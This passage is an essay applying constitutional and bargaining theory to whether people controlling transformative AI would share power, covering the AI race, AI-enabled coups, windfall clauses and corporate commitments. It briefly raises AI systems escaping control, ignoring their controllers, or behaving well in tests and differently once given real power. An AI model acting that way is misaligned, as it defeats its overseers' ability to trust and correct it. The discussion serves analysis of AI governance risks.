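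Suppose the stronger person has 12 units of food and the weaker has 4, and each could produce 2 more if he stopped guarding and stealing. A truce would give them 14 and 6, so both have a selfish reason to accept it, although the stronger would still have more than twice as much. But the weaker person may live better by theft than he could by his own work. In that case, he will respect the other's property only if he first receives some of it.

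This explains why the strong might accept limits without any veil or sense of justice. But each side only has to end up better off than it would be in a state of conflict, so the terms can be very harsh. Buchanan accepts that if one side is much stronger, the agreement may resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep slightly more than they need to survive. He concedes that this is a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery.

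Each person would do better still if he broke the truce while the other kept it. Two people can police each other, because each knows that cheating will end the truce. In a large group, one person's cheating hardly affects what the others do, so everyone is tempted to cheat. Buchanan's founders therefore appoint an outside enforcer, the state, much as two boys playing marbles might choose a referee. The boys can quit if the referee cheats, but citizens can't easily leave a state that has an army, and Buchanan admits that there is "no obvious and effective means" of restraining the enforcer.

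### A rule that enforces itself

The political theorist Russell Hardin (2014) argues in *Social Yes; Contract No* that a constitution should not be thought of as a contract. One reason he gives is that a court can enforce an ordinary contract, but nobody outside a constitution can enforce it. He argues that people mostly acquiesce in a constitution, because they do better by following its rules than by trying to change them. Similarly, someone who dislikes driving on the right still does so where everyone else does.

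Klochko and Ordeshook, in *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design*, treat the US Constitution as a means of coordination. They argue that it matters little whether the House of Representatives has 435 members or 345, or whether overriding a veto takes two-thirds or three-fifths, as long as everyone follows the same rule. In their view, the country came closest to disaster over questions the Constitution did not address, such as whether a state could secede. They recommend short, simple constitutions, since people cannot coordinate on rules they don't understand.

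People can need a common rule and still disagree about which one it should be. Suppose large and small states must choose between seats in proportion to population and equal seats for every state. They choose at the same time, and the union fails if their choices differ. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the large states, and the second is the payoff to the small ones.

| | Small states choose proportional seats | Small states choose equal seats |
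|---|---|---|
| **Large states choose proportional seats** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Large states choose equal seats** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Once both sides expect equal seats, the large states get a payoff of 1 if they accept and 0 if they alone hold out. Proportional seats would be just as stable, since the small states would accept them for the same reason. Either rule can therefore last without an enforcer, even though one side would much prefer the other.

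Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that restraining a ruler is also a coordination problem. Suppose a ruler will fall if two groups of citizens resist him together but can defeat either one alone. Neither group wants to resist unless it expects the other to join in. A clear written limit can help both groups recognize when to act, and a ruler who expects them to act will respect the limit. But the groups may disagree about what counts as a violation, or the ruler may rob one and share the proceeds with the other. Weingast finds that citizens struggle to resolve such differences without some central agreement.

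The coordination account is a good answer to Levinson's question about courts. People with guns submit to judges when they expect other people with guns to do so. The account also suggests why rules about how to make decisions might survive better than rules about what to decide, as Levinson thinks they can. Everyone who wants a law passed needs to know how Congress votes, including people who want very different laws.

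Stability is poor evidence of fairness, however. Someone enslaved in 1787 also did worse by defying the rules alone, because slave patrols and courts could punish him, so his acquiescence showed only that resistance was dangerous.

### Who can better bear disagreement

In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight argued that social rules are mostly by-products of conflicts over who gets what. Each side wants the rule that favours it, and the side that would suffer less from having no agreement can more credibly refuse to give way. The weaker side then follows the rule because it can't do better, so the rule is stable even though the two sides didn't choose it as equals.

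In the game above, the large and small states should each give in only if they think there is more than a 75 percent chance that the other side will hold out. The table shows how each side's threshold changes with the payoffs from disagreement.

| Large states' payoff without agreement | Small states' payoff without agreement | Large states give in above | Small states give in above |
|---|---|---|---|
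| 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 83% | 75% |
| 0.5 | −2 | 83% | 63% |
| 2 | 0 | Never | 75% |

In the last row, the large states prefer no union to one with equal seats. They will choose proportional seats whatever the small states do, and the small states, knowing this, will accept. Equal seats are no longer a stable outcome, even though the payoffs from agreement have not changed.

The same thing happens more gradually if the sides can compromise. A common model of bargaining gives each side what it would get without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds. If there are 4 units to share and both sides would otherwise get nothing, each receives 2. If the large states could get 2 on their own and the small states still nothing, the large states receive 3 and the small states 1.

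Elster calls negotiations threat-based bargaining when they rely on resources from outside the assembly, such as soldiers, crowds, foreign allies or the ability to wait. At Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford and Gouverneur Morris quarrelled largely about what would happen if negotiations broke down. On 30 June 1787, Bedford threatened to turn to a foreign ally, implying that disagreement would be bad for the large states, which he said "dare not dissolve the confederation", but tolerable for his own.

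Morris disputed this on 5 July. He predicted that opponents of union in the small states would make a noise for a time, but that ties of kinship and trade would prevail. He thought many people in New Jersey would follow Pennsylvania and New York. If it came to war, the stronger side would treat the losers as traitors, and "the Gallows & Halter will finish the work of the sword". If the small states had believed him, they should have given way.

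The small states held out at the Constitutional Convention and won an equal vote in the Senate. Strength in Knight's sense depends on what each side can fall back on if bargaining fails, and by that measure the small states were the stronger side. The Articles of Confederation already gave every state one vote in Congress, and they would have stayed in force if the Convention had failed. The large states wanted change more urgently, so they had more to lose from a deadlock.

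In July 1789 the French king and the assembly at Versailles bargained with each other, the king relying on soldiers for leverage and the assembly on the Paris crowds. When the king moved troops nearby, the deputy Mirabeau warned that the soldiers might forget their orders and remember that they were men. Elster points out that saying so in public may have helped to make it true. The king offered to move the assembly to a quieter town farther away, but the deputies could not accept without losing the crowds' implicit support. The fall of the Bastille on 14 July led the king to agree to withdraw his troops.

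Founders can misjudge their strength. In late August three leading deputies offered Mounier a second chamber and an absolute royal veto, the two things he most wanted, in return for concessions that included ending the king's right to dissolve the assembly. He refused and got neither. Mounier said he would not bargain over principles, but later historians have thought he was sure of winning the vote. Elster warns that bargaining theory cannot fully explain such events, because frightened or angry people do not always calculate and often cannot estimate the odds.

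Each account explains a different part of the Senate's history. The states expected to gain from a stronger union, as Buchanan's account requires, and the small ones got good terms because they could bear a failure to agree. But Delaware can no longer threaten to find a foreign ally, so its bargaining power in 1787 does not explain why it still has two senators. Under the Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote without its consent, which raises Levinson's question of why anyone respects that clause. Hardin has the best answer. Opponents of the equal vote would have to agree on a replacement and persuade others to adopt it together, and in the meantime they need a Congress whose laws people obey.

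### Why a ruler would accept a court

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson explains how a ruler could benefit from creating a body that can remove him. He imagines an island whose ruler collects taxes and occasionally has to fight a challenger. To win, a leader needs captains who bring soldiers. The captains fight in return for later payment, but once the leader has won he is tempted to keep the money, and if they expect him to do so, they won't fight.

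In Myerson's numerical example, taxes bring in 90 a year and a challenger appears every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The lowest annual wage for which a captain will fight is

wage = c × (δ + λ) / p

where c is the cost of a battle, δ the discount rate, λ the average number of challenges a year and p the probability of winning. If both sides have 30 captains, p is one half and the wage is 5 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 2.5. Paying all 30 takes 75 of the 90, leaving the ruler with 15 a year.

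After a victory, keeping these promises is worth 100 to the ruler, after discounting and the risk of losing a later battle. Cheating everyone is worth 360, because he keeps the full 90 until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. He will therefore cheat, and the captains know this before the first battle. Their threat to abandon him next time is too weak to make his promises believable.

Suppose the captains meet regularly at a court, hear each other's complaints, and can bring the ruler down at once if he cheats any of them. The ruler gains nothing by cheating, so he pays them. A leader who accepts such a court can recruit 30 captains, while a leader who refuses can recruit none against a rival with 30. Ambitious leaders therefore have a selfish reason to accept the court before they win power.

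This court only makes it easier for others to remove the ruler. It gives him no protection, unlike a court accepted as insurance. He accepts it because he could not win without supporters who trust him.

Myerson calls the rules that a leader must follow to keep his supporters' trust his "personal constitution". These rules may come to include the written constitution, particularly if he has always promised to obey it, because supporters who see him break that promise may doubt his others. A leader who rose through bribery and private violence risks less by violating the written constitution, since his supporters already expect such conduct. Myerson thinks this is one reason new democracies are fragile.

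Two features of the model limit how much fairness it can produce. The court protects only people whose mistreatment would alarm the other courtiers, so the ruler can rob everyone else, and even this protection requires that the captains be able to act together. Myerson acknowledges that Stalin and Ivan the Terrible terrorized their own courtiers, and suggests that they made people too suspicious of one another to resist. He treats such tyrants as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. That may be true, but the court still has to survive the ruler's attempts to divide it after he has won. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge the leader.

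### Restraint through dependence

Dragu and Polborn model a ruler who relies on administrators to carry out his policies. Suppose that an illegal policy would be worth 100 to him and a legal one 70 if officials worked hard on either. If officials fear punishment after he loses power, and so do only half the work on the illegal policy, it is worth 50 and he will choose the legal one. However, the officials face a coordination problem, because one official who withholds effort alone is easier to punish than a whole ministry.

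Lenders can have a similar influence. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* describes how the English Crown could borrow far more, and at much lower cost, once lenders were certain of repayment. Accepting limits on its power made the Crown better at fighting France.

Each of these rulers accepts limits because he needs something that other people can withhold. He doesn't have to imagine being someone else or expect to become an ordinary subject. Buchanan's stronger islander needs his neighbour to stop stealing, and the large states at Philadelphia needed the small ones to join. How many people benefit depends on how many the ruler needs. Myerson notes that from ancient Greece to modern Europe, military competition often led states to extend political rights, because they needed the loyalty of larger armies. By this reasoning, a ruler has no reason to share power with people whose help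 he doesn't need, and he might need almost no one's help if AI systems could fight, administer and produce for him.

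## What a controller of transformative AI could still be uncertain about

A ruler who did not need other people's help might still share power if he were unsure of his own future. In 2026 some people who expect AI to transform society argued that it will make everyone, including the powerful, unsure of their future. They compared the coming singularity, a period of change too fast to predict, to Rawls's veil of ignorance.

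### Radical change as a veil

The argument has three premises:

1. The more the world changes, the less a person's present position reveals about his future one. Armoured knights, for example, lost their high position after guns arrived.
2. AI will change the world so much that people should expect a future closer to that of a randomly chosen person than to a continuation of their present lives.
3. Someone who could end up in anyone's position has a selfish reason to want rules under which every position is bearable.

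The more radical the change people expect, the more they should therefore want fair rules now. In this argument, people still know who they are, so despite the comparison with Rawls, it is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty.

Supporters of this argument concede that it weakens if the rich will simply get richer, because the powerful would then be less uncertain and have less to lose. They reply that AI will change the value of wages, houses and particular shares, so many wealthy people will lose their position. Well-off people in Silicon Valley already worry about falling into a "permanent underclass" of people whose work nobody needs, and might give up some power now as a hedge.

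The second premise is the weakest. A controller is more like the pilot of a plane, who knows where it will land, than like a passenger who doesn't know the route. People who build AI also do not seem to think of themselves as random draws from the population. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who reports that most people she knows in the industry "think the median person is screwed". The general claim that everything will change therefore matters less than what in particular a controller would not know.

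### Controllers who are 50, 80 and 99 percent sure

In the threshold model used earlier for the veil of uncertainty, one constitution gives the ruler 90 and everyone else 10, and the other gives everyone 50. The table shows the guaranteed income that a controller would value as much as his chance of ruling. If that income is below 50, he prefers the constitution that gives everyone 50.

| Chance of staying on top | Linear utility, losers get 10 | Logarithmic utility, losers get 10 | Logarithmic utility, losers get 0.001 |
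|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 74 | 58 | 9 |
| 99% | 89 | 88 | 80 |

A controller with an even chance of winning is indifferent between sharing power and keeping it if his utility is linear, and shares if it is logarithmic. At 80 percent, he shares only if his utility is logarithmic and defeat would be very bad, leaving him with less than about 4.8. At 99 percent, he keeps power in all three cases. Even with logarithmic utility, he would then share only if defeat left him with less than about 10⁻²⁴, which is practically nothing.

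The model also assumes that sharing would protect him. Suppose he thinks there is a probability m of a disaster that leaves everyone with x under either constitution. He then prefers to share when

(1 − m) × u(50) + m × u(x) > (1 − m) × [p × u(90) + (1 − p) × u(10)] + m × u(x)

The terms containing x cancel, and dividing both sides by 1 − m gives the original inequality. A controller who is very unsure whether he will survive could therefore have no more reason to share than one who is certain he will.

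An uncertainty can work as a veil only if it meets three conditions. It must concern the controller's own position under the rules, not just the state of the world. It must still exist when he writes the rules, which it won't if better forecasting by AI has already resolved it. And it must make sharing power look safer to him than tightening his control. The candidate uncertainties differ on all three conditions.

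| What he may not know | Does it concern his position? | Does it last until the rules are written? | Could AI forecasting remove it? | What does it favour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win the race | Yes | Only if rivals write rules before the race ends | Partly | Sharing if all rivals commit, otherwise racing |
| Whether the AI will obey | Mostly the state of the world | Probably | Only if he trusts the forecaster | Caution, with or without sharing |
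| Whether someone will remove him | Yes | Yes | Partly, by exposing plots | Usually a tighter grip |
| Death or incapacity | Incapacity does | Yes | Partly | A safe succession |
| His own future values | No | Yes | Hardly | Keeping his options open |
| The fate of his descendants | Theirs, not his | Yes | Hardly, for distant ones | Privileges for the family |

### How settled is the race?

The companies racing to build the most powerful AI are the most promising case, because winning and losing would put them in very different positions. The race was still open in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, combines each model's results on several tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported in July that the number of laboratories with a model scoring above 50 had risen from two to six in six weeks, and that the lead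 held by Anthropic, an American company, had shrunk from four points to one.

Google's progress shows how quickly a laboratory can catch up. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind Anthropic's. Three weeks later, a newer Google model scored 60 on the same version, two points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

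The top of the index changed less. Anthropic led all four of these rankings, though Artificial Analysis had it tied with OpenAI on another version in September. OpenAI led on other measures. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. OpenAI was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first. The head of any of these companies would have had little reason to be 80 percent sure of winning.

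Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. But that month Artificial Analysis found that the best open-weight model (one its developer lets others download), from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 12 points behind the leading model on its index, compared with 3 on the index's previous version. Moonshot's model scored 34 percent on scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for the leader.

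The new version relies more on private test questions, which developers cannot prepare their models for, so the wider gap is probably more accurate. China is also more vulnerable than the United States to chip supply disruptions, according to research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An American company therefore had more reason to fear its American rivals than Chinese ones.

A narrow lead in AI may widen if AI speeds up the leader's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) describes an 11-week study of whether this was happening at Anthropic, conducted by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively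 attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour must have sped up for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy discoveries go first, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable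 than people, within a year.

At the old pace, a three-month lead is worth three months of progress. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would be worth what used to take six months, and at ten times the old pace, thirty months. Rivals who sped up equally would stay three months behind, but the gap in capability would keep growing as progress accelerated. A race that was open in November 2026 could therefore be over soon afterwards, even if the lead never exceeded three months.

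Controllers also know things that the public rankings leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. So each company knows more than outsiders about its own unreleased models and little about its rivals'. AI forecasting could reduce this uncertainty, but even a very good forecaster would have to guess what competitors were hiding. This secrecy keeps companies unsure about their rivals, though it also makes it easier for each to believe that it is ahead.

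### When the winner writes the rules

Uncertainty about who will win the race can act as a veil only if the rules are set before the result is known. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, describes how the rules could instead come afterward. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. The first project to build it would have to choose its systems' principles, and by default the project's governing board would have the final say, including the power to change those principles later.

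If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then decide the world's future, and others would regain power only if it chose to hand it back, for example by publishing its models.

Forethought does not predict that this will happen. Progress may run into bottlenecks, competitors may soon catch up, or the AI may escape everyone's control. The scenario becomes more likely the faster AI improves, the longer the rapid improvement lasts and the less the project depends on outsiders. The evidence from Anthropic bears mainly on speed. It is weaker evidence of concentration, since several rivals were close behind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six leading models tested on Epoch AI's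 own work met the standard expected of an employee, so the leading companies could not yet do without people.

Even if rivals write the rules before anyone has won the race, uncertainty alone may not lead them to share. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning and logarithmic utility. If both promise to share and keep the promise, each receives 50. If neither promises, the gamble is worth 30 to each. If only one promises, its prospects are worth about 22, because it will share if it wins and receive 10 if it loses, while the other company's prospects are worth about 67. Each company does better by not promising, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both promised. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Müller raised against Buchanan. Unless an agreement binds whoever wins, uncertainty about the winner mostly gives each company a reason to speed up.

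### Will the AI do what its controller wants?

A controller may not know whether his AI systems will keep following his instructions once they are powerful enough to ignore them. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that if AI can do all work better than people, neither property, nor shares in AI companies, nor guns will save anyone, not even billionaires or the heads of the laboratories. This is a good argument against trying to buy a safe place in such a future, but it fails as an argument for fair rules. Rules about who gets what don't protect anyone from a system that ignores them, so in such a disaster the controller would be ruined whether the rules were fair or favored him.

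The uncertainty matters if the choice of rules changes the likelihood of disaster. If power is shared, more people can check the AI's behaviour, and they might catch more errors. Suppose a controller with linear utility is certain to rule as long as the AI obeys, and that a disaster would leave everyone with nothing. If keeping power is worth 90 to him and sharing it is worth 50, he would share only if he thought that keeping it carried a risk of disaster above 44 percent, since 90 × 0.56 is about 50. This is true even if sharing removed the danger completely. A controller who dislikes risk would have a lower threshold. But he might equally conclude that careless rivals are the main danger and that he should keep more power to stop them.

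This uncertainty could easily last until the controller writes the rules, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently once it has real power. He could not rely on forecasts to remove the uncertainty, because the forecaster would probably also be an AI, and he would first have to trust it.

### Removal by insiders, the state or a successor

The controller could also be uncertain about his own position because he might lose control to another person, and the size of that risk depends heavily on who he is. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can seize it once it becomes dangerous. A government running its own project has no such power above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.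 The head of a company might therefore think he is quite likely to lose control, while a head of state who has taken over the same project could be much more confident of keeping it.

A controller of transformative AI could still be uncertain whether insiders will try to take power from them. *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. Each of them could threaten the others. But the paper also points out that AI could end a dictator's dependence on other people, leaving fewer people able to overthrow him.

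Small risks add up over a long reign. If a controller has a 1 percent chance of losing power each year, he has about a 60 percent chance of still holding it after 50 years. He can expect to rule for about 78 percent of those 50 years. This is above the 73 percent threshold for logarithmic utility, so he would still refuse to share. If the annual risk is 2 percent, his expected time in power falls to about 62 percent, and he would prefer to share if his utility is logarithmic but not if it is linear. These figures ignore discounting.

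*Against the permanent underclass* makes such risks look realistic by raising the question of how a new elite would protect its property, keep its monopoly on force and keep its computers running for ever. But a controller who sees these dangers can also use his resources to reduce them, for example by having AI systems watch for plots. Like an autocrat who fears a coup, he would more readily try to prevent his removal than seek protection after it. However, a controller who cannot prevent his removal, such as a company head who expects the state to step in, has reason to want rules that protect people who have lost power. The state would have to accept those rules too.

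### Death, changing values and descendants

Every human controller must expect to die, but death ends his enjoyment of power and of a fair society alike, so it gives a purely selfish person no reason to prefer either. Incapacity is different because he would live on under someone else's control. This could lead him to support legal protection for everyone, though a loyal guardian would serve him more directly. Choosing a successor in advance is also dangerous, because the successor would gain by removing him early. AI might predict his health better than doctors can, but he would still have to decide whom to trust.

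The controller may also want different things in twenty years. His position would be the same, and he would have a reason to keep his options open. Forethought uses similar reasoning to support a temporary arrangement among democratic governments, to be renegotiated after a fixed number of years, because people could design a world government better with more thought and help from AI. The international satellite organization Intelsat began with a temporary arrangement of this kind. A controller acting alone could instead use this reasoning to keep full control until he had decided what he wanted. If he feared that power would corrupt him, he might want to bind himself early, but then he would be acting on something other than self-interest. Forecasting could do little to reduce his uncertainty, since his future values depend partly on choices he has yet to make.

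At Philadelphia, George Mason told rich delegates to protect the lowest citizens because their own descendants would soon be among them. A controller's uncertainty about their descendants' position would outlast the other uncertainties, because the distant future remains hard to predict even with excellent forecasting. But that uncertainty depends on families continuing to rise and fall. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that when AI replaces labour, those who already hold power become more entrenched. Children of poor parents could then no longer overtake a ruler's descendants through talent and hard work.

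But only one descendant can rule at a time. If the controller and each of his descendants have two children, he will have 32 descendants in the fifth generation, and most of them will need some protection from the one in charge. The controller could provide it by reserving privileges for the family, as Venice's nobles did. Mason's argument would give him a reason to protect people outside the family only if he thought the family might lose its privileges altogether.

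### When the veil would be thickest

The best case for a natural veil combines several of these uncertainties. In late 2026 the leading companies were a few points apart, each company's government could take it over, and nobody had shown how to hold on to such power for decades. Losing might also mean losing everything. A risk-averse person in that position should have been willing to give up a lot for a guaranteed share, even without being unusually public-spirited.

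The counterargument is that uncertainty about who will win the race ends when somebody wins it, and the winner can then use AI to reduce most of the remaining uncertainty. The risk of disobedient AI gives the winner no reason to prefer impartial rules, because disobedient AI would hurt everyone whatever the rules were. Fear of rivals inside the project leads more readily to surveillance than to rights. This counterargument is stronger for anyone who already controls transformative AI. The case for a veil applies to people who are still competing for control, only one of whom will win.

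The veil should therefore be thickest when several contenders have similar chances, when they expect progress to speed up but cannot tell who will gain most from it, and when their AI cannot yet replace soldiers and officials. It should also be thicker for company heads than for heads of state. Even a clear leader would have some reason to share at this stage. Forethought warns that countries left out of a project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack the project to prevent a world government. It recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

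Late 2026 fits this description fairly well, but the situation may not last. If progress compounds as in Cotra's extrapolation, contenders might have less than a year to agree on terms, and any early commitment would still have to bind the winner after the uncertainty had gone.

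## Whether impartiality devices could bind those who control transformative AI

None of the devices can restrain a controller of transformative AI unless somebody imposes it. A government, a group of rivals, the company's own staff or the controller himself could do so, but they have to act while he still has something to lose by refusing.

| Device | Who could impose it | When | If the controller refuses |
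|---|---|---|---|
| A court that protects losers | Rivals by treaty, or the state that governs the company | Before one contender expects to rule for good | Police or soldiers enforce the ruling, if they still obey the court |
| A rule that takes effect after a delay | A legislature | Before anyone knows who will lead when it starts | The state shuts down or seizes his computers |
| An assembly chosen by lot | A legislature, or the company itself | While its decisions can still bind him | He ignores its advice |
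| Publicity | Inspectors, staff or journalists | While he needs customers, workers or voters | Some of them abandon him |

### Promises made while the prize is remote

A contender can also bind itself, which is easiest long before it wins. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. The contract would be in force before any company had a serious prospect of earning such profits, so companies would sign it behind Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty. The amount a company owed would depend on its profits as a share of world output.

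| Part of the profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion that year. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would have an expected cost of about $650 million for a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching that level and staying there. That is roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that American law would allow directors to sign, because courts judge such a decision by what directors could expect at the time.

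Keeping the promise would cost far more than making it. At the 10 percent discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use, $488 billion a year for ever is worth about $4.9 trillion when the payments begin, some 7,500 times the expected cost of signing. The company would have an enormous incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and they concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company from deliberately breaking it.

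OpenAI adopted a limit of this kind in 2019, when it created a profit-making arm under its nonprofit. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to the nonprofit. It also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

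In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap's terms had changed so that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world of many such companies. He also wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars, which is presumably easier to raise by selling ordinary shares.

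Altman had a point about the cap's level. Ignoring dilution, someone who bought in when the company was worth $3 billion would have reached the limit at $300 billion, its valuation in early 2025, when it was still far from dominating the world economy. But that is a reason to raise the cap, not to abolish it. A cap that applied only to profits above 1 percent of world output would have cost investors almost nothing unless one company came to dominate, the situation Altman said the cap was for.

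Outsiders with legal power saved part of the old structure. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but the revised plan explicitly removed the profit caps, as critics at Not For Private Gain pointed out. By October 2025 the nonprofit held shares worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). It will now receive a shareholder's portion of any future windfall instead of everything above a cap.

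Formal power may achieve little, as OpenAI's independent directors had already found in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Almost all of the company's employees, many of whom had a stake in its profits, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had agreed to go. The rule had kept directors with a financial stake from outvoting the others, but it gave the board no way to make employees accept its decision.

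From 2023, Anthropic was committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had also cited its rivals, but to argue that its promise about money was unnecessary rather than useless.

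Companies could have foreseen both arguments and written them into their promises as conditions. The political economist Andy Hall suggests doing so in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). A company would accept outside review, including the power to halt its work, if and when its main rivals did the same. In the earlier example of two equally matched companies, a company that was alone in promising to share its winnings made itself worse off. A conditional promise leaves the company no worse off if its rival refuses, and both benefit if the rival agrees. The company no longer has to fear being the only one bound, though somebody must still enforce the promise on the winner.

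### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants governments to do the enforcing. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, and in November he outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Self-regulation cannot be enough, he argues, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would require:

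- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
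- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argued big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses building many small custom models cannot. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. Because computing gets cheaper every year, ever smaller companies would exceed that fixed threshold.

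Amodei's position resembles Havel's when Havel campaigned for a strong presidency. He may sincerely believe that the law is necessary, and it may also be what a self-interested market leader would ask for. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. These steps burden the company, but they don't rule out self-interest, because a company that has already accepted a burden gains if the law imposes the same burden on its competitors.

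Self-interest explains some of the proposals better than others. Reporting and testing requirements burden large companies less than small ones. Amodei also wants strong export controls on chips for China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's rivals. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest because it would most disadvantage whoever has the best model, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic. Slower progress would also make a lead of a few months less valuable. But a leader who fears being overtaken may welcome a law that slows everyone.

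Legislators could answer Sacks's complaint about the fixed line fairly simply, by defining a frontier model relative to the largest training runs of the day. This would keep start-ups outside the law as computing got cheaper. Anthropic's support for or opposition to that change would be better evidence of its motives than its essays are. A drawback is that safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's argument deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's, because light regulation suits people who invest in start-ups.

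By early December 2026, nobody had imposed an impartiality device on the leading AI companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of those companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, and that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two safety bills. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, but one scholar Stanton interviewed expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

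### When rulers no longer need people

Even a strict law binds a company only because the state can send police or soldiers to enforce it. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could free whoever controls it from this kind of restraint. Its premise is that rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to produce what they tax, and any of these groups can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

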